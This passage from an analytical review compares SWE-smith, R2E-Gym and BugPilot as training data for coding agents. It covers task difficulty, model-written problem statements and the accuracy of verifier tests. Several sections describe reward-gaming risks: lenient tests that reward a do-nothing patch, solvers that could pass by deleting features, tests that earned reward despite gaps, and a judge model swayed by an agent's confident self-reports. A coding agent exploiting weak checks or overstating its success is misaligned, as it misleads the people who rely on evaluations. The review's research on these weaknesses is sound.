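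SWE-bench scores 5.01 on this scale and SWE-Gym 5.62. The LM Rewrite and Combine bugs score similarly, at 5.27 to 5.72. PR Mirror bugs score 4.88, but Procedural and LM Modify bugs score only 3.60 and 3.30, and these two types make up two thirds of the collection. The average, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, is about 4.1. By this measure, the typical SWE-smith task is easier than the typical human-built one, although some types of planted bug are just as hard.

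The measure is crude. On tasks held back from its training, the rating model matched the developers' ratings 68% of the time. Always answering "medium" would have matched about 54% of the time, because the developers put that share of the tasks in that group. The model never rated an easy task as hard or a hard task as easy, but small differences in score still mean little. The 0.26-point gap between 5.27 and 5.01 would appear if the model rated one task in fifteen a level too high.

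The difficulty model's accuracy on planted bugs is also unchecked, because the developers rated only real ones. Its input is just the statement and the patch, so its ratings can't account for how hard the faulty line is to find, and even a single wrong character can take an engineer all afternoon.

An agent's success rate is more direct evidence of difficulty, and it partly supports the ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the SWE-smith tasks rated easy, 41.0% of those rated medium and 17.0% of those rated hard. In a separate experiment with 1,000 tasks of each type, it solved 74.5% of Procedural tasks, 55.7% of PR Mirror tasks and 50.7% of LM Rewrite tasks. With the same scaffold, it solved 58.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

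PR Mirror and LM Rewrite tasks thus seem about as hard for this model as the benchmark's tasks, even though the agent could read the tests. But they are not necessarily good tasks. Unlike the benchmark's, they had no human screening, so some of the failures may come from vague task statements.

### Which tasks train a model best

Yang and colleagues compared the tasks in a series of small training experiments. In each, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the student, and the score was the share of SWE-bench Verified that the student solved. They kept the number of trajectories equal within each experiment, which makes these comparisons fairer than most in the field. Their weakness is that the students solved few of the benchmark's tasks. A score of 9% is 45 tasks out of 500 and has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

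The rated difficulty of the training tasks made no clear difference to students' scores. Four students each trained on 500 successful trajectories, with average difficulty ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% respectively. Scores did not rise steadily with difficulty, but the 2.8-point spread is small enough to be chance, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

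This favours easy tasks for fine-tuning, because the teacher needs more than three times as many attempts at hard tasks to produce the same number of successes. The result does not apply to reinforcement learning, which depends much more on the solve rate.

SWE-smith found that trajectories from tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, so it allowed at most three per task. The paper describes this as a problem with easy tasks, but given the experiment on difficulty, the harm may come from the repetition itself.

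The results by type of bug, with 507 trajectories for each student, were as follows:

| Bug type | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| LM Modify | 5.7% (± 1.5) |
| Procedural | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| LM Rewrite | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| PR Mirror | 9.2% (± 1.7) |

PR Mirror scored highest, but its lead over Procedural is only 0.6 points, or three benchmark tasks, which is far inside the reported margins. The only sizeable gap is between LM Modify and the rest, with LM Modify 3.5 points below PR Mirror. The paper does not define the margins. If they are standard errors, the 3.5-point gap is about one and a half times its own standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If they are 95% intervals, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The margins are larger than the standard errors one would expect from 500 tasks and smaller than the expected 95% intervals, so their size does not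 show which they are.

A program that deletes conditions at random doesn't imitate programmers, but its bugs trained the student about as well as the projects' real bugs. Realism may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for a small model still learning to search a repository and run commands. This casts some doubt on one possible explanation for a weakness in LM Modify, that deliberate bugs are unlike the mistakes programmers make. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) argues this about earlier methods in general.

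*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes models that plant more realistic bugs after being trained on real fixes in reverse. Human evaluators compared these bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, and in 55.9% of the pairs they thought the planted bug was more likely to occur in practice.

Comparing equal numbers of trajectories also leaves out a practical advantage of the procedural bugs. They cost nothing to generate, and the teacher solved a third more of them than of the PR Mirror bugs, so the same number of tasks yields more training data. The supply of PR Mirror bugs is limited because the 128 projects had only 2,344 suitable pull requests.

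### Model-written and original bug reports

Some of the old pull requests behind the PR Mirror tasks came with an issue that a user had written, so Yang and colleagues could compare invented bug reports with real ones. They prepared 600 of these tasks with four kinds of problem statement and trained a student on 259 successful trajectories from each kind.

The student scored 7.8% (± 1.8) with the users' own issues and 7.7% (± 1.5) with model-written issues, a difference of less than one benchmark task. With fixed templates, which might list only the faulty files and the type of bug, it scored 6.4% (± 1.5). All four scores lie within 1.4 points, so the experiment could not reliably distinguish even a template from a real bug report. The results don't suggest that model-written statements are worse, but the experiment could easily have missed a disadvantage of two or three points. It also covered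 only real defects from the projects. A model may find it harder to write a natural complaint about a fault that no user ever encountered.

In the remaining version, the problem statement was the code of a fail-to-pass test and its output. The teacher solved more tasks this way (390 of 600, compared with about 320 for either kind of issue), but the student scored 7.3% (± 1.9), slightly lower than with issues. The difference in score is again well within the margins.

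The effect on the student's behaviour was much larger. A student trained on model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 benchmark runs, while one trained on tests did so in 127. The teacher could already see the test, so it had no reason to write a script that reproduces the bug, and the student did not learn to do this routinely. On the benchmark, where the tests are hidden, such a script is often the agent's only way to check its repair. So a task that is easier to solve and produces more data can still teach a worse way of working.

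Issue templates had a similar drawback. The teacher's trajectories contained 379 different actions with templates and 550 with model-written issues, so templates gave the student a narrower range of behaviour to imitate.

### More projects, or more of one project

Yang and colleagues tested the value of variety by training students on 700 trajectories from procedural bugs in 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects. Each doubling of the number of projects raised the score by roughly the same amount. This is the clearest argument for the SWE-smith approach, since adding a project takes about eight minutes of human work.

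An agent that will work on only one project may do better if it is trained on that project. A student trained on 700 trajectories from SymPy scored 21.2% on the benchmark's SymPy tasks, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 100 projects. Giving the 32-billion-parameter SWE-smith model the same extra training raised its score from 33.3% to 42.4%. The test had only 22 tasks, so each improvement amounts to about two tasks. These results are consistent with Shen and colleagues' result for Django, but would be weak evidence on their own.

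### The 40.2% result and the comparison with SWE-Gym

For their main result, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 successful trajectories. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best published result at the time for an open model of that size. This gain shows that a model can learn a great deal about repairing real bugs from tasks with mostly artificial bugs.

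Little of this carried over to other programming languages. On 300 real issues from projects in nine languages other than Python, the trained model solved 8.4% and the untrained one 6.5%, a difference of about six tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43%. The researchers looked at some of the attempts and found that the trained model had written Python-like code in files that were plainly in another language. All 128 projects in the collection are mainly in Python, so its variety did not extend to the languages in this test.

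A Qwen model of the same size trained on SWE-Gym had scored 20.6%, about half of the SWE-smith score, but with only 491 trajectories. For a closer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 500 trajectories from randomly chosen SWE-smith tasks. They used the same teachers as SWE-Gym, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, instead of the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This model scored 28.2%. The paper reports a lead of 8.2 points over SWE-Gym, although the difference from SWE-Gym's published score is 7.6 points.

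This still does not isolate the effect of the tasks, because the two models ran in different scaffolds. SWE-smith used SWE-agent and SWE-Gym used OpenHands, both to collect trajectories and to run the final test. Changing the scaffold can change a score by more than the gap between these two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solves 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands. But a scaffold that suits Claude may not suit a small student model, so SWE-Gym did not necessarily have the advantage. The mix of teacher models could also differ. Claude produced 535 of the 624 successful trajectories from which SWE-smith drew its 500, and a different proportion in SWE-Gym would affect what its model learned.

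Zhao and colleagues later removed most of these differences. They collected new trajectories for both sets of tasks with one teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, and one scaffold, OpenHands, and trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. SWE-smith's earlier lead of about eight points disappeared. The model's score rose from 22.0% to 54.8% with SWE-Gym and to 54.6% with SWE-smith, a difference of one benchmark task.

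The result doesn't show that individual tasks in the two sets are equally good, because the researchers do not state how many trajectories each set supplied. SWE-smith has twenty times as many tasks and may have needed more of them to achieve the same result.

Shen and colleagues had found that SWE-smith trajectories barely improved a newer Qwen model. In this experiment, trajectories from a newer teacher on the same tasks improved a newer Qwen model by more than 30 points. The two studies used different models and scaffolds, but the old trajectories, rather than the planted bugs, may well have limited the earlier gains.

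Zhao and colleagues are less favourable to SWE-smith, concluding that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data. Their evidence is a score of 64.0% after training on their own collection, Scale-SWE, which consists of tasks from past pull requests in 5,200 projects. But SWE-Gym's bugs are also real, and it did no better than SWE-smith. Scale-SWE is also not entirely human-built, since models wrote its problem statements and fail-to-pass tests. Its lead could instead come from the number of trajectories it supplied (71,498) or from its use of far more projects than the other collections.

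## R2E-Gym: tasks rebuilt from commits, with model-written descriptions and tests

SWE-smith gets around the shortage of suitable pull requests by planting new bugs. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead takes real bugs from commits. Programmers fix many bugs without anyone filing an issue, so a project's commits contain more repairs than SWE-bench's method can use. A commit doesn't come with a problem statement and may not include tests, so Jain and colleagues had a language model write whatever was missing.

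Jain and colleagues built 8,135 tasks this way. For training, they used only the 4,578 tasks from ten projects that are not in SWE-bench. People wrote both the bug and the fix in every task, so the training results mainly show how well models can write problem statements. Jain and colleagues also studied model-written tests in unusual detail, but the training tasks did not use those tests.

### From a commit to a task

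Jain and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects with many commits, then used fixed rules and a judging model to filter the commits. A commit could change at most five files and 100 lines, not counting tests. This keeps the tasks small; the average fix in SWE-bench Pro, at 107 lines, would exceed the limit.

Each task uses the project as it was at the time of the commit, and old code often runs only with old versions of the software it depends on. The researchers wrote scripts that try combinations of versions until the project installs. They call this step semi-manual and hard to scale.

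The pipeline then identifies the fail-to-pass tests the same way SWE-bench does. If a commit has no tests, a model is given the reference fix and writes some. Jain and colleagues do not say how many tasks depend on model-written tests.

Seeing the fix helps the model write tests that work, but may also lead it to test details specific to that fix. *SWE-ABS* reports this problem in the extra tests GPT-5 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, therefore recommends checking that such tests both accept other correct fixes and reject wrong ones.

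The last step is *back-translation*, in which a model writes the request that might have led to a given solution. Given only the code change, the model often wrote generic statements. Jain and colleagues noticed that people's bug reports often include a failing example and its output, so they also gave the model the commit message, the failing tests and the test results before and after the fix. For the leap-year bug, these would show that a test expected 366 and got 365, so the model could write a complaint about those two dates.

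The prompt tells the model to include a few lines of test code but not to reveal the solution. The published examples suggest that the model sometimes reveals it anyway. The title of one, about thumbnails in the image library Pillow, states that calling "load()" before "draft()" makes "draft()" fail. That is the cause of the bug, and it nearly gives away the fix, which is to swap the two calls. Another example begins "After merging branch '0.18'", a detail that probably comes from the commit message and few users would mention. Statements like these may make tasks easier than the original bugs were for the people who fixed them. Jain and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

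### Why the same tasks are called both synthetic and human-authored

Jain and colleagues call their method synthetic data curation, and *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) uses the same term. Together AI, which helped train an agent on these tasks, calls them "real-world". Sonwane and colleagues group R2E-Gym with synthetic bugs when they review earlier work, but with human-authored edits when they compare datasets in the same paper.

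Both labels are partly right, because they describe different parts of the task:

| Part of the task | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Code, defect and reference fix | People |
| Fail-to-pass tests | People if the commit included tests, otherwise a model |
| Problem statement | A model |
| Installation | People, with scripts that try combinations of versions |

Treating R2E-Gym as human-built data is sound when comparing kinds of bug but misleading when comparing problem statements. Sonwane and colleagues had a model sort bugs by type and found that R2E-Gym's mix was similar to SWE-bench's, whereas SWE-smith had too many logic errors. The similarity is to be expected, since people made the bugs in both R2E-Gym and SWE-bench.

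R2E-Gym's tasks come from ten projects, compared with 128 for SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues found that training on tasks from more projects gave better scores.

R2E-Gym and SWE-smith are similar in difficulty. Sonwane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, using the same scaffold, solved 63.5% of R2E-Gym tasks and 65.9% of SWE-smith tasks. GPT-5 did better on SWE-smith (77.5% against 68.7%), but GPT-4o did slightly better on R2E-Gym. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so R2E-Gym is not easier than that benchmark by this measure. However, people did not screen R2E-Gym's tasks as they did the benchmark's, so faulty tasks may explain some of the difference. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes R2E-Gym as "relatively simpler" than the mixture of tasks used to train its own agent.

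### Training on model-written and real problem statements

Jain and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the 4,578 tasks and kept 3,321 successful trajectories, which came from 2,048 of the tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on these trajectories and compared them with SWE-Gym's models, which started from the same Qwen models. The scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model size | Before training | SWE-Gym | R2E-Gym |
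|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.8% (± 1.3) | 10.6% (± 2.1) | 19.0% (± 1.0) |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.0% (± 1.6) | 16.4% (± 2.0) | 26.8% (± 1.4) |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% (± 1.3) | 20.6% (± 2.1) | 34.4% (± 1.2) |

The largest model's 13.8-point lead is too big to be chance, but it does not show that R2E-Gym's tasks are better. SWE-Gym's model learned from only 491 trajectories, about a seventh as many. Some of those came from GPT-4o, a weaker teacher, and the two projects used different scaffolds. Even with the same tasks, the score fell from 34.4% to 30.4% when Jain and colleagues trained on the teacher's actions without its written reasoning.

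The lead also varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model led by one point, well within the margins of error.

In a more direct comparison, Jain and colleagues trained a model on 400 trajectories from tasks with real GitHub issues and, separately, on 400 from tasks with model-written issues. The model scored 28.0% after training on the real issues and 27.8% after training on the model-written ones, a difference of one benchmark task. They conclude that procedurally generated tasks can be as useful for training as real ones.

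The number of trajectories was the same in both cases. Jain and colleagues do not say where the tasks with real issues came from, so the two sets may have differed in projects or difficulty. They also leave it unclear whether the tests differed, because they compare only the statements in the main text but write in a caption that both statements and tests were synthetic. They do not give the model's size, but they probably used the largest model, because the 14-billion-parameter one scored only 26.8% even with all the data.

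R2E-Gym gives no error margins for this comparison. As explained earlier, two equally good models can easily differ by up to four points on this benchmark, so the result does not rule out a disadvantage of that size for model-written statements. In SWE-smith's comparison, users' issues and invented ones also led to nearly equal scores, and together the two experiments make a large disadvantage unlikely. Neither shows whether a model writes equally good statements for commits that never had an issue, which are the main reason R2E-Gym needs model-written statements.

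The experiment also helps to explain the lead over SWE-Gym. With 400 trajectories from real issues, the R2E-Gym model already scored 7.4 points more than SWE-Gym's model did with 491. It had not trained on any model-written statements, so that part of the lead must come from the teacher, the scaffold or the choice of projects. Going from 400 to 3,321 trajectories added the remaining 6.6 points or so. Model-written statements contributed to that gain by making more tasks available, but running the teacher several times on fewer tasks might have achieved some of it.

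### How well generated tests separate right patches from wrong ones

If an agent makes several attempts at a problem, someone has to choose which patch to submit. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference fix or set of hidden tests to help with the choice. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write tests from the problem statement alone. This *testing agent* is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate 2,203 trajectories of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It can read the project's existing tests and run code, and it writes ten tests at a time.

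To see how useful such tests are, the researchers ran them on right and wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. They also examined tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without exploring the repository. They defined two measures. Let Pass(*p*, *t*) be 1 if patch *p* passes test *t* and 0 if it fails. The maximum of this over a group of patches is 1 if at least one of them passes. Then:

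- Test *t* separates the patches if the maximum over the right patches differs from the maximum over the wrong ones.
- Test *t* is toxic if the maximum over the wrong patches is greater than the maximum over the right ones.

A test is toxic if at least one wrong patch passes it and no right patch does. Such a test also counts as separating, because the two groups of patches get different results on it, even though the wrong patches do better.

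Suppose an agent has produced three patches for the leap-year bug. One is correct, one carelessly adds a day whenever the second date falls in a leap year, and one changes nothing that matters. Three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct patch | Careless patch | Useless patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024 is 366 days | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1 January to 1 February 2024 is 31 days | Pass | Fail | Pass |
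| 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024 is 365 days | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last test is toxic, perhaps because the model that wrote it repeated the mistake in the original code. By the formula, it is also the only one of the three that separates the patches, since each of the others lets one wrong patch pass. But the first two tests work well together, because the correct patch passes both and each wrong patch passes only one. Adding the toxic test would leave the useless patch tied with the correct one.

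Jain and colleagues found that for most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The example shows that this measure can make a set of tests look worse than it is. The measure also gets stricter with more patches, because a single wrong patch that passes can disqualify a good test.

Many of the tests were poor. A large share passed on the original, broken code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even with the correct fix, mostly because of mistakes in the tests. In one example, the testing agent wrote tests for a Django change to an error message, but most of them crashed, so they could not distinguish between patches. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a few problems.

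These failure rates are for tests written by the testing agent, which had no reference fix to check them against. They do not apply to the tests in R2E-Gym's training tasks, which had to fail before the reference fix and pass after it. That check removes tests that miss the bug or crash on the correct code. The models were also from 2024, so newer ones may write better tests.

### A judging model that reads the whole attempt

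Jain and colleagues also tried choosing patches with a model that judges each attempt without running anything. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. The model reads the problem statement, the trajectory and the final patch, then answers yes or no to whether the patch is correct. Each patch's score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P is the probability the model gives each answer. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it rarely produces ties, unlike a count of passed tests.

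For each SWE-bench Verified problem, Jain and colleagues collected 26 attempts from their 32-billion-parameter agent and had the judge choose one. Its choices solved 42.8% of the problems. When they trained a judge to look at the patch alone, the share fell to 37.6%. Whether a patch is correct depends only on the patch and the problem, so they concluded that the first judge relies heavily on other signals, especially the agent's commentary.

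The R2E-Gym paper gives an example from SymPy in which the judge accepted a wrong patch. The researchers measured the model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of text influences its calculations, across the trajectory. The passages with the highest weights were remarks like "Great! The fix works." This suggests that an agent that sounds confident could mislead such a judge, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what caused a decision.

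R2E-Gym's own results suggest that most of the 5.2-point drop came from removing the agent's actions and their results, rather than its commentary. A judge that saw the trajectory without the agent's thoughts still reached 41.4%, only 1.4 points below the full version. The actions and results can be good evidence, since they include the output of any tests the agent ran, so a judge that uses them isn't necessarily relying on a superficial cue.

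### The hybrid score

Choosing patches by tests worked about as well as using the judge. With the testing agent's tests and the project's existing tests, the chosen patches solved 43.7% of the problems. Both methods stopped improving after a fairly small number of attempts. Jain and colleagues then combined them, giving each patch a hybrid score:

*H* = *J* + *T*

*J* is the judge's score if the patch is among the *n* that the judge rates highest. Otherwise, *J* is minus infinity, which rules the patch out. *T* is the number of generated tests the patch passes, or 0 if another remaining patch passes more of the project's existing tests, because the patch has then probably broken something that used to work.

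Suppose *n* is 3, and four patches do equally well on the existing tests. Patch A has a judge's score of 0.9 and passes 6 generated tests, B has 0.7 and passes 8, C has 0.6 and passes 8, and D has 0.2 and passes 10. Patch D is eliminated because of its low judge's score, even though it passes the most tests. The others have hybrid scores of 6.9, 8.7 and 8.6, so the method chooses B. Because *J* is never more than 1 and *T* is a whole number, the judge's score mainly determines which patches remain and then breaks ties.

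| Way of choosing among 26 attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Generated and existing tests, without the judge | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Full method without the limit to the top *n* | 49.8% |
| Full method | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The project's existing tests, which people wrote, account for more than half of the improvement over the judge alone. The generated tests add another 3.6 points, or 18 problems. Jain and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but chance matters less here than in a comparison of separately trained models because every method chooses from the same patches. Limiting the choice to the judge's top *n* patches adds 1.2 points, probably because it keeps toxic tests from promoting patches that the judge scored low.

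Using extra compute to write tests also raised the score more than using it to make more attempts. Adding five attempts to the original 16 raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. The 51.0% score is not comparable with the scores of agents that get one attempt. The same agent scores 34.4% without selection among multiple attempts.

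Jain and colleagues used the testing agent's tests to rank finished patches, not as a training reward. A test that every patch fails doesn't change the ranking, but if a reward required patches to pass it, no attempt would ever earn the reward. A toxic test can cause at most one wrong choice in ranking, but using it as a training reward would train the model to produce more patches of the wrong kind.

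*Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes this kind of problem in a model trained with reinforcement learning to write tests. Some of its tests earned the reward despite having gaps, so the measured improvement overstated how much the tests had improved.

### How accurate the training tasks' own tests are

The tests in R2E-Gym's training tasks matter more for training, because they were used to select which of the teacher's trajectories the student imitated. They have since also been used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Together AI describes an agent, DeepSWE-Preview, that was trained for six days on 64 processors, using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks.

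Jain and colleagues never measured how accurate these tests are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Arctic-SWE* for 3,515 R2E-Gym tasks that had passed the usual check with the reference fix. For each task, an agent built on a Qwen model tried to write wrong patches that looked plausible and correct patches that differed from the reference fix, then ran the training tests on them. Liu and colleagues did the same for Scale-SWE and SWE-rebench V2, a collection drawn from pull requests.

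| Finding | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 28% | 22% | 36% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 8% | 23% | 18% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| Statement leaves out a requirement, otherwise sound | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Sound as published | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Other faults, or no verdict | 4% | 10% | 4% |

R2E-Gym has the largest share of sound tasks, and its tests reject correct patches least often. One reason may be the limit on the size of its commits, since a small repair leaves less room for different solutions. A model also wrote the task statements after seeing the tests, so it could mention what they require. This may matter less than commit size, because models also wrote Scale-SWE's statements from the tests, and Scale-SWE's tests reject correct patches more than twice as often.

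The most common fault in R2E-Gym is that its tests are too lenient, and writing the problem statement from the tests does not prevent this. In one Pillow task, a function that should invert an image crashes on pure black-and-white ones. The only fail-to-pass test calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received full reward.

These figures depend on a model's judgement of which patches were wrong. The 28% could be too high if the model misjudged some patches, or too low if it missed wrong patches that would also have passed. The 8% is not comparable with the 55% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, because the methods differed. The published counts also do not separate human-written tests from model-written ones, so they do not show which kind is more often at fault.

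R2E-Gym also has an unusual scoring rule. A patch earns the reward only if every test gives its recorded result, including the tests that fail even with the reference fix. A patch that also made one of those tests pass would earn no reward.

The tasks are still useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. They chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmark, but scores stayed near 60% for much of the run, so the gain does not depend on one unusually high score. The model improved even though it learned nothing from about half of its attempts in the first 127 updates, because they were in groups of eight that all failed (35% of attempts) or all succeeded (17%).

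Liu and colleagues also checked whether stricter tests would improve training. They took 4,889 tasks with lenient tests from the three collections, 857 of them from R2E-Gym, and had a model make the tests stricter. The model could see the reference fix and run the code, and they told it to test only what the issue or the project's public behaviour required. They then trained two models on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter tests. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 updates.

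The 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly two points by which Liu and colleagues' repeated runs differ, though they appear to have trained only one model on each set. Zhang and colleagues detected no benefit from stricter tests on SWE-Gym, but those tests still missed most of the false acceptances. Liu and colleagues selected only tasks whose tests were known to be lenient, so there was more to gain. Their result suggests that models can improve human-built verifiers, at least when the models have a correct fix to check their tests against.

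## BugPilot: bugs that agents cause by accident

R2E-Gym's bugs are accidental, but the supply is limited to bugs that programmers have already fixed. SWE-smith can add new bugs to any project that has tests, but most of them are small, deliberate edits. With BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues tried to produce new bugs that are also accidental. An agent adds a feature to a working project, and if its code breaks an existing test, the result becomes a training task. People wrote the original project and its tests, while a model wrote the bug and the problem statement.

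SWE-smith's LM Rewrite method also gets its bugs from a model's accidental mistakes, but that model rewrites only one function, whereas BugPilot's agent can change anything in the project.

### Asking for a feature, or for a bug

Sonwane and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent on the 128 projects that SWE-smith had installed. They asked the agent to choose a suitable new feature and implement it without breaking anything, and to make the change complex, with related edits in at least two files. If any of the project's tests failed afterwards, a model wrote a bug report from the test output.

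In the calendar library, the agent might add an option to count only working days. While rewriting the function that counts days to support this, it might accidentally omit 29 February and break the leap-year test. The bug report would then describe the missing day and might not mention the new option.

According to a caption in the paper, if no test fails, the pipeline prompts the model to keep changing the code until one does. The paper doesn't include the text of this prompt, so it is unclear how accidental those later bugs are.

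For comparison, Sonwane and colleagues also asked the same agent to add bugs on purpose. Each bug had to break an existing test and be so subtle that finding it would require a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its data. The paper calls these deliberate bugs BugInstruct and the accidental ones FeatAdd.

### How hard the bugs are

Three models attempted each kind of task in the same scaffold. Their solve rates, with their SWE-bench Verified scores in that scaffold, were:

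| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | Requested bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The previous section gave Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified as 70.8%. That matches its score in a different scaffold, so 66.9% is the fairer figure here.

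Accidental bugs were the hardest for Claude and GPT-5, by 13 to 14 points. The paper says they were the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o solved fewer of the requested bugs. The order of the other tasks also depends on the model. Requested bugs were about as hard as R2E-Gym's for GPT-5 but clearly harder for Claude.

Claude wrote the accidental bugs, but the results give little support to the idea that they are hard for Claude simply because it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. If that were the reason, GPT-5's lead over Claude should be unusually large on these bugs. It is 12.0 points, compared with 11.6 on SWE-smith and 13.2 on requested bugs.

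### Whether the unsolved tasks are broken

A low solve rate can also mean that tasks are unfair, as Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. Sonwane and colleagues do not report whether they checked for this or how many tasks Claude failed in all four attempts.

Every accidental bug has at least one solution, because undoing the agent's change makes the tests pass again. But the solver doesn't see that change, and the bug report may not describe the behavior the tests check for. The paper prints nine of these reports as examples, and at least five look doubtful.

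In one example, the agent had added a "technology" category to Faker, a library that generates made-up data. An existing test failed because it compares the list of categories with a fixed list. The bug report describes the problem as an unexpected category in the library's output. Nothing is wrong with the new code, and a programmer who wanted the feature would update the test. In another example, a test in the Pygments library failed with a message congratulating the programmer on improving a colour contrast and asking them to run a script that updates the stored values.

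Two more reports contain little beyond the claim that some examples in the documentation fail, and one of them adds that the software itself seems to work. According to the fifth, a function should match NumPy by stacking an array with three columns on top of arrays with four, but NumPy raises an error in that case.

Sonwane and colleagues chose these reports to illustrate different categories of bug, so five in nine is not an error rate. The examples show that the pipeline lets such tasks through. It counts every test failure as a bug, but adding a feature often makes a test fail because the test checks for the old behaviour.

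The verifier has a related weakness. As far as the paper describes it, the verifier contains only tests that existed before the feature, so a solver could pass by deleting the feature. In the calendar example, that would restore the leap day and remove the option to count working days. In the Faker task, a solver that followed the bug report would more or less delete the feature.

Training results also suggest that many of Claude's failures were not due to broken tasks. When Sonwane and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on accidental bugs, its average reward passed 50% by the 25th step, above Claude's solve rate of 41.4%. Some of Claude's failed attempts must therefore have been at tasks that a weaker model could learn to solve. However, the run drew 1,600 problems and the paper counts only 785 accidental bugs, so the model probably saw many tasks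 more than once. Part of the increase could come from remembering them or from learning to delete features.

### How natural the bugs are

Sonwane and colleagues argue that accidental bugs resemble human ones because they cover a similar range of types. To compare them, they used OpenAI's o3 to summarise the bugs from several datasets and group the summaries into ten categories, such as logic errors, missing imports, and mishandled special values. A model then assigned each bug to a category after reading its report and the code change.

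The accidental bugs were spread more evenly over the categories than the requested bugs or SWE-smith's bugs, and their mix was closest to those of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. Most of the requested bugs fell into two categories: outdated or shared data, and mistakes in copying data.

The instructions probably explain much of that narrowness. The five kinds of bug they suggested all involve shared data or data that changes unexpectedly. A more varied list might have produced more varied bugs, so the comparison does not show that deliberate bugs are narrow in general.

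The sorting is also questionable. The model put the Pygments contrast problem under copying mistakes, and put a bug in how a library combines web addresses under the handling of files and other resources. The code changes may justify these choices, but the paper doesn't mention any human check of them.

By size, the accidental bugs look very different from everything else:

| Tasks | Files changed | Net lines added |
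|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 36.0 |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| Requested bugs | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Accidental bugs | 4.2 | 415.9 |

About half of the 415.9 lines were documentation, which leaves roughly 207 lines of code per bug, still far more than the 9 for SWE-smith. About half the files were new. The changes are this large partly because the agent was asked to make a complex change in several files.

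These figures don't show whether the bugs are natural, because they compare the changes that caused BugPilot's bugs with the patches that fixed SWE-bench's. A person may also introduce a bug while adding hundreds of lines of code, and someone may fix it years later by changing five. Fixes for accidental bugs could be just as short, but the paper doesn't give the size of the solvers' fixes.

A more important difference is that BugPilot keeps only bugs that existing tests catch, which a programmer would normally notice before submitting the code. A bug that a user reports has usually got past the project's tests, which is why its fix comes with a new one. BugPilot's tasks are therefore more like repairing a colleague's unfinished work than answering a user's complaint. Such repair is a real part of programming, but SWE-bench Verified doesn't test it. SWE-smith's planted bugs have the same limitation.

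### What students learned from them

To test training value, Sonwane and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 5,621 successful Claude trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then gave copies of the 32-billion-parameter model about 1,200 more trajectories each, from one kind of task per copy. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluation runs, were:

| Training | 32 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
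|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| First round only | 49.9% | 41.1% |
| First round, then R2E-Gym | 50.7% | Not reported |
| First round, then SWE-smith | 50.5% | Not reported |
| First round, then requested bugs | 49.9% | Not reported |
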